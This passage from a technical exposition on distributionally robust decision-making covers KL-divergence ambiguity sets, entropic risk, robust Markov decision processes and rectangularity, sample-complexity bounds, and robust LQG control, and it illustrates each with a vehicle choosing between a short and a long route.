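Because the added cost grows roughly with the square root of the radius, even a very small ball has a noticeable effect. On the short route, a radius of 0.001 raises the cost by 24 per cent. The first small increase from zero adds the most cost per nat, and quadrupling the radius roughly doubles the added cost. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same rate of growth for all smooth φ-divergences.

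The expansion is most useful when the exact problem is hard. Lam's example is the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, where one unknown distribution generates every arrival and service time. The problem is no longer convex because the worst-case model must use the same distribution for every customer. The first two terms of the expansion are still the nominal mean and a root term, but the variance in the root term is now that of g(x), the sum over all draws of the expected cost given that that draw equals x. An analyst can estimate g by simulating the nominal model, without searching for a worst-case model.

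### Large radii and heavy tails

As the radius grows, α shrinks and the reweighting becomes more extreme. At radius 1, α is about 25 and the slip probability is 0.36. At radius 4, α is about 14 and the slip probability is 0.93. Once the radius reaches −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6, a slip is certain in the worst case and the expected cost is 101.

The formula gives the same threshold. The slip's own contribution to E0[exp(c/α)] is 0.01 exp(101/α), so

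α log E0[exp(c/α)] + αρ ≥ 101 + α(ρ − 4.6).

Once ρ is at least 4.6, the right-hand side is never below 101 and approaches 101 as α goes to zero, so the formula has a limiting value there and no minimum at a positive α. Hu and Hong prove that, in general, α reaches zero exactly when the cost has a highest possible value with positive nominal probability κ and the radius is at least −log κ. This threshold can be very low if the worst outcome is common, as it is for the vehicle waiting for a tow.

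The radius also limits the probability of a high cost when the nominal model is correct, which gives a use for radii of several nats that may look absurdly large as measures of doubt about the model. Under the nominal model, the probability that the cost reaches its worst-case expected value is at most e^(−ρ), by Markov's inequality applied to exp(c/α). At radius 3 this limit is about 0.05. Hu and Hong show that requiring a non-positive expected cost under every model in a ball of radius log(1/β) is equivalent to the Bernstein approximation, an established way to guarantee that the cost is positive with probability at most β when p0 is correct. An engineer who fully trusts the model but wants a margin against bad luck can therefore end up solving the same problem as one who distrusts it.

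All of this requires E0[exp(c/α)] to be finite for some α. Bounded and Gaussian costs satisfy this condition. A cost with a heavy right tail does not, and Hu and Hong prove that its worst-case expected value is infinite at every positive radius.

Suppose the short route's cost had no upper limit, and its nominal probability of exceeding x were 1/x² for every x ≥ 1. The nominal expected cost would still be 2. To build a bad model, scale p0 by 1 − ε for some small ε, and spread the remaining probability ε over the outcomes that cost more than x, in proportion to their nominal probabilities. The divergence of the new model from p0 is at most 2ε log x. Those outcomes have an average cost of 2x, so the expected cost rises by 2ε(x − 1). With ε fixed, the expected cost therefore grows linearly in x, while the divergence grows only logarithmically.

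With a radius of 0.001, the agent's opponent can set ε to at most about 0.000036 at x = 1 million, which adds 72 to the expected cost. At x = 1 billion, the limit is about 0.000024, which adds about 48,000. The added cost grows without bound as x increases, so no value of x is the worst. Any two plans with tails like this have the same infinite worst-case cost, so the agent cannot choose between them.

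Capping the cost gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on the cap. A nominal model made from a finite record already has such a cap, since no outcome in it costs more than the largest recorded value. Changing the divergence does not necessarily help either. Every total variation ball contains a KL ball, by Pinsker's inequality, so it has the same problem, and Hu and Hong show that the Hellinger distance does too. They suggest also limiting the factor by which a model may multiply any nominal probability. With a limit of 10, the expected cost in the example could not exceed 20.

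A stricter divergence is another option. In *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, an economic study of people who pay for information and distrust their prior beliefs, Melo (2026) derives the worst case for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, where it depends on a power of the cost instead of an exponential. A chi-squared ball needs only a finite variance to give a finite worst case. A lognormal cost has finite variance, but the cost in the example does not, so its worst case would still be infinite.

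### A fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius

The ball allows any model up to a divergence of ρ and none beyond it. Instead, the agent can allow every model but charge for divergence at a fixed rate α. It then values a plan at the maximum, over all models p, of

E_p[c] − α D(p||p0).

By the inequality from the derivation, E_p[c] ≤ α log E0[exp(c/α)] + α D(p||p0), the penalized cost E_p[c] − α D(p||p0) is at most α log E0[exp(c/α)]. The reweighted model p_α attains this maximum, which is called the *entropic risk* of the plan. When α is large, the entropic risk is roughly the mean cost plus the variance of the cost divided by 2α. As α falls towards zero, it approaches the highest possible cost.

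An agent that trusts p0 completely but weights losses by exp(c/α) therefore makes the same choices as one that cares only about average loss but fears that p0 is wrong, because both rank plans by entropic risk. The risk-sensitive controllers of the 1970s minimise entropic risk, so they also guard against errors in the model, even though their designers treated the probabilities as known. Hansen and Sargent used the penalty form in their work on distrust of economic models, and economists class it among the "variational" preferences.

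The fixed-radius and fixed-penalty forms are closely related but different rules. Melo states that a single plan's worst-case cost over a ball of radius ρ is its entropic risk plus αρ, provided α is the multiplier for that radius. At radius zero, the worst-case cost is the nominal mean, not the entropic risk. The multiplier also differs between plans, so the two rules can lead to different decisions.

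At radius 0.02, the short route has a worst-case cost of 4.56, and the vehicle takes the long route. The short route's multiplier at that radius is about 77. If the vehicle instead uses a fixed penalty of 77 per nat of divergence, the short route's worst-case model is the same as before, with a slip probability of 0.036. But the vehicle now subtracts a penalty of 77 × 0.02 ≈ 1.54 from the route's cost and values it at 3.02. The long route still has a value of 4, because its cost is the same under every model and its worst case requires no divergence. The vehicle therefore takes the short route.

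No fixed set of models, whether or not it is a ball, has a worst-case expected cost equal to the entropic risk of every plan. Doubling all costs doubles the expected cost under each model, so it also doubles the maximum over a fixed set, but it does not simply double entropic risk. With α = 77 and all costs doubled, the short route's entropic risk rises from 3.02 to about 11.0, more than three times as much. The worst-case slip probability rises from 0.036 to 0.119, because a slip does twice the damage while the penalty per nat stays the same. The long route's value only doubles, to 8, so the vehicle switches to it. An agent with a fixed ball would make the same choice before and after the doubling.

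In finance, entropic risk is called a *convex* risk measure but not a *coherent* one, because a coherent measure must scale exactly with the losses. Föllmer and Knispel set out the theory of convex measures, which penalise models in this way, as a basis for capital requirements. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues conclude that risk-sensitive control has no distributionally robust formulation because entropic risk is not coherent. They cite as an advantage of their own controller that the designer knows exactly which noise distributions it guards against.

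Their conclusion holds for a set fixed in advance, but after solving a particular problem with a penalty, the agent can often find a ball that leads to the same policy. If minimising over policies and maximising over models can be done in either order, the best policy for a given α is also a robust policy for the ball whose radius is the divergence of that policy's worst-case model. This radius changes with the costs, so the same α can imply very different amounts of doubt about the model in different problems. The radius is a pure number, while α is in units of cost per nat, so an agent that switches from euros to cents must multiply α by 100 to keep its decisions the same.

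## Ambiguity over many steps

The nominal model can be wrong at each step of a plan, and over many steps the errors can compound. For example, the model may be wrong about both the chance that the vehicle slips into a ditch and how long a tow takes. Iyengar (2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) handle this by placing a separate ambiguity set around the nominal model at each state and action.

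### The robust Bellman equation

In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state s and action a has a set P(s,a) of possible distributions over the next state. Here P(s,a) is a KL ball of radius ρ around the nominal distribution p0(·|s,a). Each time the agent takes action a in state s, nature picks a distribution from P(s,a). Let v(s) be the lowest worst-case expected cost that the agent can secure from state s onwards. It satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*,

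v(s) = min over a of { max over p in P(s,a) of E_p[ c(s,a,s') + γv(s') ] }.

The ordinary Bellman equation has p0 in place of the maximum over p. By the duality formula for a single decision, the inner maximum equals

min over α > 0 of { α log E0[ exp( (c(s,a,s') + γv(s'))/α ) ] + αρ }.

To see errors compound, suppose the slip cost of 100 is the expected total of costs that build up hourly. Each hour in the ditch costs 20, and a tow comes with nominal probability 0.2. The expected cost of the ditch is 20/0.2 = 100, so the short route still has a nominal cost of 2. The trip always ends eventually, so the example needs no discounting. With a ball of radius 0.01 at each state and action, the lowest tow probability is about 0.146, which gives the ditch a worst-case cost of about 137. The highest slip probability is about 0.027. The short route's worst-case cost is therefore 1 + 0.027 × 137 ≈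 4.7, and the vehicle takes the long route. With a fixed slip cost of 100, the short route's worst-case cost at this radius was 3.70, and the vehicle took it.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, an agent can solve the equation by repeated substitution. Let Tv denote the function obtained by substituting v into the right-hand side, and suppose two functions u and v differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed model p, replacing v with u changes the expected cost by at most γd, because the immediate cost stays the same and γ multiplies the future cost. This bound holds for every p, so the maximum over p also changes by at most γd, and so does the minimum over actions. Tu and Tv therefore differ by at most γd in any state.

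A map with this property is a *contraction*. With γ = 0.9, each application reduces the distance between two functions by at least a tenth. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting point. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), an earlier version of the 2005 article, gives a proof of this kind. The proof uses no special property of KL divergence and does not require the sets to be convex.

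The resulting algorithm is *robust value iteration*:

1. Set v(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state s and action a, search for the α > 0 that minimises the dual expression above, and store the minimum as Q(s,a).
3. Replace each v(s) with the smallest Q(s,a) over the available actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no v(s) changes by (1 − γ)ε/(2γ) or more. In each state, choose the action with the smallest Q(s,a).

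If the searches in step 2 are accurate enough, the policy's worst-case cost is within ε of the lowest possible. The dual expression is convex in α, and the minimising α lies between zero and the range of possible costs divided by ρ, so each search can repeatedly halve that interval according to the sign of the slope. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that these searches multiply the computing time by a factor that grows only with log(1/ε), and say that robustness adds practically no computing time.

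Iyengar's timings are less favourable to the robust method. On random problems with ten actions and γ = 0.9, robust and ordinary value iteration both needed about 150 sweeps, but the robust version took nearly twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000. These runs used chi-squared sets and code that Iyengar had not optimised, so they are weak evidence of how long a good KL implementation would take.

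### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices elsewhere. This assumption is called *rectangularity*. In the version used so far, *(s,a)-rectangularity*, the full ambiguity set is the product of the sets P(s,a). Under (s,a)-rectangularity, some robust policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, separates the states but lets one constraint link the actions available in a state. Suppose the vehicle can choose between two short routes, north and south, each with a nominal slip probability of 0.01, and the two routes' KL divergences may add up to at most 0.02. If the vehicle always goes north, the worst-case model has the whole 0.02 on that route, and the cost is 4.56. If the vehicle tosses a fair coin, the worst-case model has 0.01 on each route, and the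 cost is 3.70. The long route has a cost of 4, so the coin toss is the best of these options, even though always taking the same short route is worse than taking the long one.

The coin works as a hedge, as it did with Ellsberg's urn, because nature must choose a model before the coin lands. With (s,a)-rectangular sets, nature in effect chooses after the action is known, so randomising gains nothing. Ou and Bi describe this timing as the main difference between the two versions, and add that s-rectangular sets generally lead to less conservative policies.

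Both versions exclude links between the probabilities at different states, which are common in practice. Suppose the short route crosses a bridge and then a valley, and a slip on either adds 100 to the cost. In frost, the slip probability is 0.02 on the bridge and 0 in the valley, and in rain these probabilities are reversed. The expected cost is 3 in either weather. A rectangular set that contains both models must also contain one in which the slip probability is 0.02 in both places, which raises the expected cost to 5. A vehicle that plans with this set takes the long route because of that model, even though no weather produces it.

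Without rectangularity, the robust Bellman equation still has a solution, but it need not equal the true worst-case cost. In the weather example it gives 5 for the short route instead of 3. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that computing the true worst-case cost for general sets is *NP-hard*, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that this result covers even the evaluation of a single fixed policy, with finitely many states and a set described by linear inequalities. The best policy may also have to be randomised and depend on the past.

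Ou and Bi sketch a proof that translates a logic puzzle into a robust decision process. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. States represent clauses, and transition probabilities of 0 or 1 represent truth values. The difficulty arises because a variable that appears in several clauses must have the same value in all of them, which makes the choices in different states depend on one another. If each clause had its own variables, one could settle the clauses separately and the puzzle would be easy. Rectangularity similarly makes the choices in different states independent.

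The hardness result applies to sets in general, but some sets with links between states are still manageable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that only s-rectangular models are tractable "in all generality", but they identify many others that are "weakly tractable". Li and colleagues cite a related result: if the Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for every policy, then some s-rectangular set gives the same values. An agent therefore needs either a special structure or a different recursion to keep links between states.

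### One ball per step or one ball per trajectory

Instead of a ball at each step, the agent can place a single ball around the distribution of whole trajectories. The *chain rule* for KL divergence connects the two. Under a given policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and the policy's own action probabilities. In the ratio between two models, the action probabilities cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging over trajectories from the first model gives

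D(P||P0) = E_P[ Σ_t D( p(·|s_t,a_t) || p0(·|s_t,a_t) ) ],

where P and P0 are the distributions of the whole trajectory under p and p0. If each of T steps has a ball of radius ρ, the trajectory's divergence can be as large as Tρ.

Suppose the vehicle makes 50 independent trips by the short route. Raising the slip probability from 0.01 to 0.03 produces a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats per trip and 0.66 nats in total. The change is hard to detect on any one trip, but it lowers the chance of completing all 50 without a slip from 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent to 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

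The table gives two worst cases for each type of ball, one for an agent whose loss grows with every slip and one for an agent whose only goal is to avoid any slip.

| Ambiguity set for 50 trips | Highest expected number of slips | Lowest chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.50 | 61% |
| Radius 0.0132 for each trip | 1.50 | 22% |
| Radius 0.0132 for the whole series | 0.62 | 52% |
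| Radius 0.66 for the whole series | 1.50 | 7% |

With a single radius of 0.66 for the whole series, nature has the same total budget as with 50 separate balls but can divide it among the trips in any way. If every slip does the same harm, an even division is best for nature, and the expected number of slips is 1.5 under both sets. If only the first slip matters, nature can save budget by distorting the model only until that slip occurs, which reduces the chance of having no slips to 7 per cent. If one trip carries a valuable cargo, nature can use almost the whole budget on that trip and raise its slip probability to about 0.27, whereas separate balls limit the probability to 0.03 on every trip.

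A trajectory ball is not rectangular, because divergence spent on one step leaves less for the others. It can still be tractable. If R is its radius and nature may change the transition probabilities as the trajectory unfolds, the duality formula applies to the total cost. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the agent can then pick a trial value of α and work backwards with

w_t(s) = min over a of { α log E0[ exp( (c(s,a,s') + w_{t+1}(s'))/α ) ] }.

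The agent adds αR to the value at the starting state, repeats the calculation for other values of α, and keeps the policy with the lowest sum. The calculation for each α solves the risk-sensitive control problem of the 1970s. However, the agent may later want to change its plan. If it draws a new ball of radius R around the remaining steps after each trip, nature regains its full budget, the best α changes, and the original policy may no longer be best. With separate balls, the same recursion gives the best action in each state whenever the agent plans, so the agent has no reason to change its policy.

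### Whether separate balls are too pessimistic

The usual objection to separate balls is that they allow every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose the 50 trips use 50 different roads, and the vehicle has estimated each slip probability from a separate record of 100 trips. An estimate near 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a true value of 0.03 is two standard errors away. Independent errors partly cancel when added, so the standard error of the expected number of slips is only about 0.07. The separate balls allow the expected number to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, an increase of 14 standard errors.

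If all 50 trips use the same road, however, they share one estimate, and its error does not cancel across trips. The standard error of the expected number of slips is then about 0.5, so a rise to 1.5 is again only two standard errors. A slip probability of 0.03 on every trip is one plausible hypothesis, and if it were true, 50 trips would on average provide only 0.66 nats of evidence for it over the nominal model, a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. The pessimism of the separate balls therefore depends on whether the errors at different steps have a common cause. If they do, a vehicle that excludes shared errors from its ambiguity set to avoid pessimism will underestimate its risk.

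Critics also object that nature can pick a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same state, when many real environments do not change. However, Iyengar proves that this freedom does no extra harm if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that in discounted problems with an infinite horizon, the optimal worst-case value is also the same whether nature's choices are fixed or can vary. Over a finite horizon the two values can differ, but the gap shrinks at the rate γ as the horizon grows. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore derive their sets from data on the assumption that the environment is fixed, then solve the easier problem in which it can vary.

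Iyengar observes that an agent facing a fixed but unknown model should not stick to a stationary policy, since it could learn from what happens. In the discounted problem, though, learning cannot lower the worst-case value. If the fixed model has the worst distribution at every state and action, given the robust value function v, even an agent that knew the model from the start could not achieve an expected cost below v. Learning helps when the true model is milder, but the worst-case value does not reflect that benefit.

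Iyengar's tests give some early evidence of how much the pessimism reduces reward. He generated random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the agent decides at each of 10 or 20 steps whether to stop and collect a reward. He estimated the transition probabilities from simulated data and placed a KL ball around each row. With balls at the 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy collected about 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary one under the estimated model, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. He called the tests, which covered three simulated cases, preliminary. They also had no links between states, so they do not test the case where the objection is strongest.

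### Learning from samples

Robust value iteration requires the nominal probabilities, but an agent often has only samples from them, supplied by a simulator or a record. Ordinary *Q-learning* uses these samples directly. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the cost of each action, and after each observed transition to s' it moves the estimate slightly towards the target c(s,a,s') + γ min over a' of Q(s',a'). Each target is noisy but correct on average given the current estimates, so the noise cancels over many updates.

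The same approach fails for a KL ball. With a single sample of value x, the average of exp(x/α) is just exp(x/α), so the dual expression becomes x + αρ. Minimizing over α drives α to zero and leaves x, whatever the radius ρ. An agent that updates this way is therefore running ordinary Q-learning and learns the nominal values.

Larger samples reduce the bias but don't remove it. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is still too low on average, and fitting α to the sample lowers it further. On the short route at radius 0.1, the true worst-case cost is 9.05, but estimates from 100 simulated trips each average about 7.1. Averaging over many batches of 100 removes the noise but not this bias.

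Robust versions of Q-learning correct this with *multi-level Monte Carlo*. Let Y_n be the average estimate from 2ⁿ samples. The correct value is the limit of Y_n, which equals

Y_0 + (Y_1 − Y_0) + (Y_2 − Y_1) + …

The algorithm picks a level n at random and draws 2ⁿ⁺¹ samples. It computes one estimate from all the samples and one from each half, then subtracts the average of the two half-sample estimates from the full-sample estimate. It divides this difference by the probability of picking level n and adds the result to a single-sample estimate. On average, this adds the differences from every level to the single-sample estimate, which removes the bias. The probabilities of high levels must fall fast enough to keep the expected number of samples finite, but slowly enough that dividing by them does not make the estimate vary too much. If the algorithm caps n, a small bias remains, and Roch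 and colleagues designed their version to have a smaller bias than the standard method.

The alternative is to estimate the whole nominal model and then run robust value iteration on it. The bias remains, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

### How many samples are enough

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calculated how many samples this second approach needs. They assume a simulator that can produce transitions from any state and action. For KL balls at each state and action, they show that a total of about

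S²A / ( ε² ρ² p² (1 − γ)⁴ )

transitions is enough to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which had made the robust problem look far harder than the ordinary one.

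With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1, p = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula still gives about 2 trillion transitions. This is a proven upper bound, and Yang and colleagues had no explicit lower bound for KL sets to compare it with.

The number of samples needed has to depend on p to some extent. An agent that has never seen a slip cannot tell whether the nominal slip probability is 0.01 or 0. At radius 0.1, the short route's worst-case cost is 9.05 if that probability is 0.01 and 1 if it is 0. The agent has to wait about 1/p trips on average for the first slip. The number of samples in the formula grows with 1/p², so halving p quadruples it. Yang and colleagues' corresponding limits for total variation and chi-squared sets do not contain p.

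At very small radii, the factor 1/ρ² probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The factor grows without limit as the radius ρ approaches zero, but at radius zero the problem is ordinary planning, for which a finite sample is enough. Such a factor can arise in a proof because α can be as large as the range of costs divided by ρ, and α multiplies any error in the estimated logarithm.

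For s-rectangular KL sets, the limit has A² in place of A because the best policy may be random and the proof has to cover every random policy. If the agent has a fixed record instead of a simulator, the number of samples it needs depends on how often the least common state-action pair appears in the record. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must explore for itself, using total variation sets. The agent's total shortfall in worst-case value over K episodes grows only with √K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. The agent trains under the nominal model throughout. If nature could change the transitions during training, the learning problem would be NP-hard.

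More recent work has concentrated on long-run average cost, where no discount factor makes the Bellman operator a contraction. For an average cost g per step, the robust equation becomes

g + h(s) = min over a of { max over p in P(s,a) of E_p[ c(s,a,s') + h(s') ] },

where h(s) measures how much extra cost the agent incurs by starting in state s. Adding a constant to h adds the same constant to both sides, so the equation determines h only up to a constant, and simple repetition may fail to converge. Roch and colleagues use *Halpern iteration*, which mixes each new estimate with the initial one. At step k the new estimate has weight k/(k + 2), so the initial one gradually loses its influence.

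They prove that their method finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case average after about

SAH² / ε^(2+o(1))

samples, for both KL and chi-squared sets. H is the largest difference in h between two states under an optimal policy and its worst-case model, and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as ε goes to zero. Studies from 2025 had found a way to measure distance under which the operator does contract, but their bounds depend on an unknown contraction rate. Other methods from that year, which first estimate the model, reach essentially the same rate as Roch and colleagues, but at least one of them needs to know parameters of the problem in advance.

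Both ρ and p affect when the stated rate applies, although neither appears in it. The theorem assumes that under every policy and every model in the set, the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A KL ball violates this condition if it is large enough to include a model in which a rare but essential transition never happens. In the ditch example, the ball includes a model with no tow once its radius reaches −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

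If the long-run average depends on where the agent starts, a single number g is not enough. Wang and Atia replace it with one number for each state and solve two linked equations. In terms of costs, nature first makes the long-run average as high as possible, then uses the costs along the way only to break ties. They prove that if these equations have a finite solution, a version of Halpern iteration finds an optimal policy in finitely many steps. The result applies to planning with known ambiguity sets and includes no sample bound.

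Li and colleagues study discounted problems with continuous states, where a bound that grows with the number of states gives no guarantee. The number of samples their method needs grows roughly as 1/ε², and approximating the value function adds a further error. But their sets consist of mixtures of a few given simulators, unlike KL balls. An earlier guarantee for approximate value functions required that no model in the set multiply a nominal transition probability by 1/γ or more. KL balls easily violate this condition. At the radius where the vehicle's two routes have equal worst-case costs, the worst-case model triples the slip probability, so γ would have to be below one third.

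## Linear control with uncertain noise

An agent with a continuous state usually has to approximate its value function, but in one important family of problems it can compute the best policy exactly. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control* assumes that

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t and y_t = C x_t + v_t.

Here x is the state, u is the action and y is what the agent observes. The agent knows the matrices A, B and C. The process noise w and the measurement noise v are Gaussian with mean zero, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action.

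Under the best policy, a Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state, and the agent multiplies that estimate by a matrix, the *gain*, to get its action. The gain depends on the dynamics and the costs but not on the noise. The noise affects only the filter, and only through the relative sizes of its sources, so doubling every noise covariance doesn't change how much weight the filter gives each observation.

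### A controller with no guaranteed margin

A linear-quadratic controller that observes the whole state exactly can tolerate large errors in its model. In continuous time, the system stays stable even if the actuator delivers anywhere from just over half to many times the commanded force. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that LQG controllers, which have to estimate the state, have no such guarantee.

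His counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + noise and dx₂/dt = x₂ + gu + the same noise.

The controller assumes that the actuator strength g is 1, and it observes only x₁, with measurement noise. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The controller's gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's is d = 2 + √(4 + s), where s is the intensity of the process noise relative to the measurement noise. The system can be stable only if

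g < 1 + 1/(fd).

With q = s = 60, both gains are 10, and an actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and s make this margin arbitrarily small. If the controller could observe both variables exactly, any g above 0.2 would keep the system stable.

Doyle's example has an error in the dynamics, while a noise ambiguity set describes errors in the distribution of w and v. Such a set covers errors in the dynamics only if it lets the noise depend on the state or the action.

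### One step with a KL penalty

Suppose the agent observes x0 exactly, chooses u and reaches x1 = x0 + u + w, where w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² under the nominal model. The cost is x1² + u². Let m = x0 + u be the position the agent aims for. The nominal expected cost is m² + σ² + u², so the best action is u = −x0/2, with a gain of 1/2 that does not depend on σ².

Now let nature choose any distribution for w, at a penalty of α per nat of KL divergence. The agent's worst-case penalised cost is then its entropic risk, which requires one Gaussian integral:

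E0[exp(x1²/α)] = exp( m²/(α − 2σ²) ) / √(1 − 2σ²/α).

Taking the logarithm, multiplying by α and adding u² gives

u² + [α/(α − 2σ²)] m² − (α/2) log(1 − 2σ²/α).

The last term does not depend on u, so the penalty changes the decision only by raising the weight on m² from 1 to α/(α − 2σ²). At σ² = 1 and α = 4, the weight is 2 and the best action is u = −2x0/3.

The worst-case density is proportional to the nominal density times exp(x1²/α), so it is also Gaussian. Its variance is 1/(1/σ² − 2/α), which is 2 here, twice the nominal variance. Its mean is m instead of zero, so on average the noise pushes the state further from the target.

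If x0 = 3, the nominal policy sets u = −1.5 and the robust policy sets u = −2. When the nominal model is correct, their expected costs are 5.5 and 6, so robustness adds 0.5. Under the robust policy's worst-case model, where the noise has mean 1 and variance 2, the expected cost is 10.5 for the nominal policy and 10 for the robust policy.

The larger gain comes entirely from the shift in the mean. If only mean-zero distributions were allowed, the worst-case variance at this penalty would still be 2, but the expected cost would be m² + 2 + u², and the best gain would return to 1/2. An agent that observes the state exactly and is unsure only about the size of the noise should therefore expect a higher cost but has no reason to act differently.

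### The breakdown point and H-infinity control

As α falls towards 2σ², the weight on m² grows without limit and the gain approaches 1. At α = 2σ² the worst-case cost is infinite for every action, because spreading out the noise raises the expected cost by more than it raises the penalty.

*H-infinity control* has a similar limit, although it uses no probabilities. It treats w as an arbitrary disturbance and charges nature γ² per unit of squared disturbance. For one step, nature maximises (m + w)² + u² − γ²w², and the result is

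u² + [γ²/(γ² − 1)] m².

The two weights are equal when γ² = α/(2σ²). Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so the KL penalty is α/(2σ²) per unit of squared shift. The breakdown point α = 2σ² corresponds to γ = 1. No controller can guarantee a smaller γ in this problem, since a disturbance w adds w² to the cost even when the agent aims exactly at the target.

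Over several steps the breakdown comes sooner, because a bad state also raises later costs. The table extends the one-step problem to several steps, with σ² = 1 and a cost of x² + u² at each step. Nature can react to the state.

| Steps left | Nominal gain | Gain at α = 4 | Worst-case noise variance at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 22 |

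With α = 3, the worst-case cost is finite for one step and infinite for two. With α = 4, it is finite for any number of steps, but with any smaller value it becomes infinite once the horizon is long enough. A designer who picks a penalty on a short problem and reuses it on a longer one can therefore have no solution. A KL ball of fixed radius keeps the worst-case cost finite over any finite horizon, because the minimisation over α rules out values that make the cost infinite.

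### A KL ball around each noise term

In *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025) study the full LQG problem, where the agent sees only noisy observations. They place a separate KL ball around the nominal Gaussian distribution of the initial state and of each noise term at each step. Every distribution in the balls has mean zero, and the noise terms are independent under every model. The horizon is finite, and the agent knows the dynamics exactly and can take actions of any size.

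Fochesato and colleagues prove that a linear policy is optimal, even though the balls contain many non-Gaussian distributions against which a nonlinear policy might do better. They first rewrite the policy in terms of *purified observations*. To compute these, the agent simulates a noise-free copy of the system with the same actions and subtracts its output from the real output. The difference depends on the noise but not on the actions, which makes the expected cost convex in the policy.

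The proof then traps the robust problem between two simpler ones:

1. For an upper bound, the agent may use only linear policies, while nature may use any distribution whose covariance matches that of some Gaussian in the ball. This enlarges nature's set, because among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from a Gaussian nominal model. The cost of a linear policy depends only on covariances, so the problem reduces to choosing matrices.
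2. For a lower bound, nature may use only Gaussians, while the agent may use any policy. Against Gaussian noise a linear policy is best, by the classical theory, so this problem reduces to the same choice of matrices.

The bounds are equal, so the original problem has the same value, and a linear policy and Gaussian noise solve it. These form a *saddle point*, meaning that neither the agent nor nature can do better by changing its choice alone.

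Fochesato and colleagues find the saddle point by iterating between the two sides. Given the current noise covariances, the agent's best response is an ordinary LQG controller. Given the current policy, nature's best response splits into a separate problem for each noise term, with the solution

Σ = (Σ̂⁻¹ − 2F/τ)⁻¹,

where Σ̂ is the nominal covariance and F measures how strongly that noise term affects the cost. A search over the single number τ makes the divergence equal the radius. With Σ̂ = 1, F = 1 and τ = 4, the formula gives the variance of 2 from the one-step example. If each side jumped straight to its best response, the iteration could oscillate, so each moves only part of the way. In the continuous-time version of this scheme, the gap between the policy's worst-case cost and the lowest cost achievable against nature's current choice shrinks exponentially.

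In a simulated system with two state variables, the true noise distributions were drawn at random from balls of radius 1. Over 5,000 runs, the robust controller had an average cost of 0.629, against 0.659 for standard LQG, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Costs varied so much between runs that this difference is only about two standard errors if the two sets of runs were independent. One would also expect the gain to be small when the true distributions are random members of the set rather than the worst ones.

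### Other divergences and the effect of larger noise

Little in the proof is specific to KL. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any divergence with two properties. The Gaussian must be the closest distribution to the nominal model among distributions with the same mean and second moments, and the moments of the Gaussians in the ambiguity set must form a closed, bounded and convex set. The 2-Wasserstein distance, KL and several others qualify. The result also holds for long-run average cost, under standard conditions on the system. In most cases the nominal distribution must still be Gaussian. For general distributions, even estimating the state is #P-hard.

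They also allow the noise a nonzero mean and prove that this doesn't help nature. A fixed bias is predictable, so the agent can cancel it with a constant correction, and nature does more harm by using its budget to increase the variance. The one-step example gives a different result because x0 is known there and the mean nature chooses depends on it. In their model, nature chooses the noise before the initial state is drawn, and the noise must be uncorrelated with that state.

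The worst-case covariance is at least as large as the nominal one in every direction. Taşkesen and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that a designer who doubts the model should inflate the noise covariances and then solve the ordinary problem. In small random test problems, the robust policy had a much lower worst-case cost than the nominal policy and almost the same cost when the nominal model was correct.

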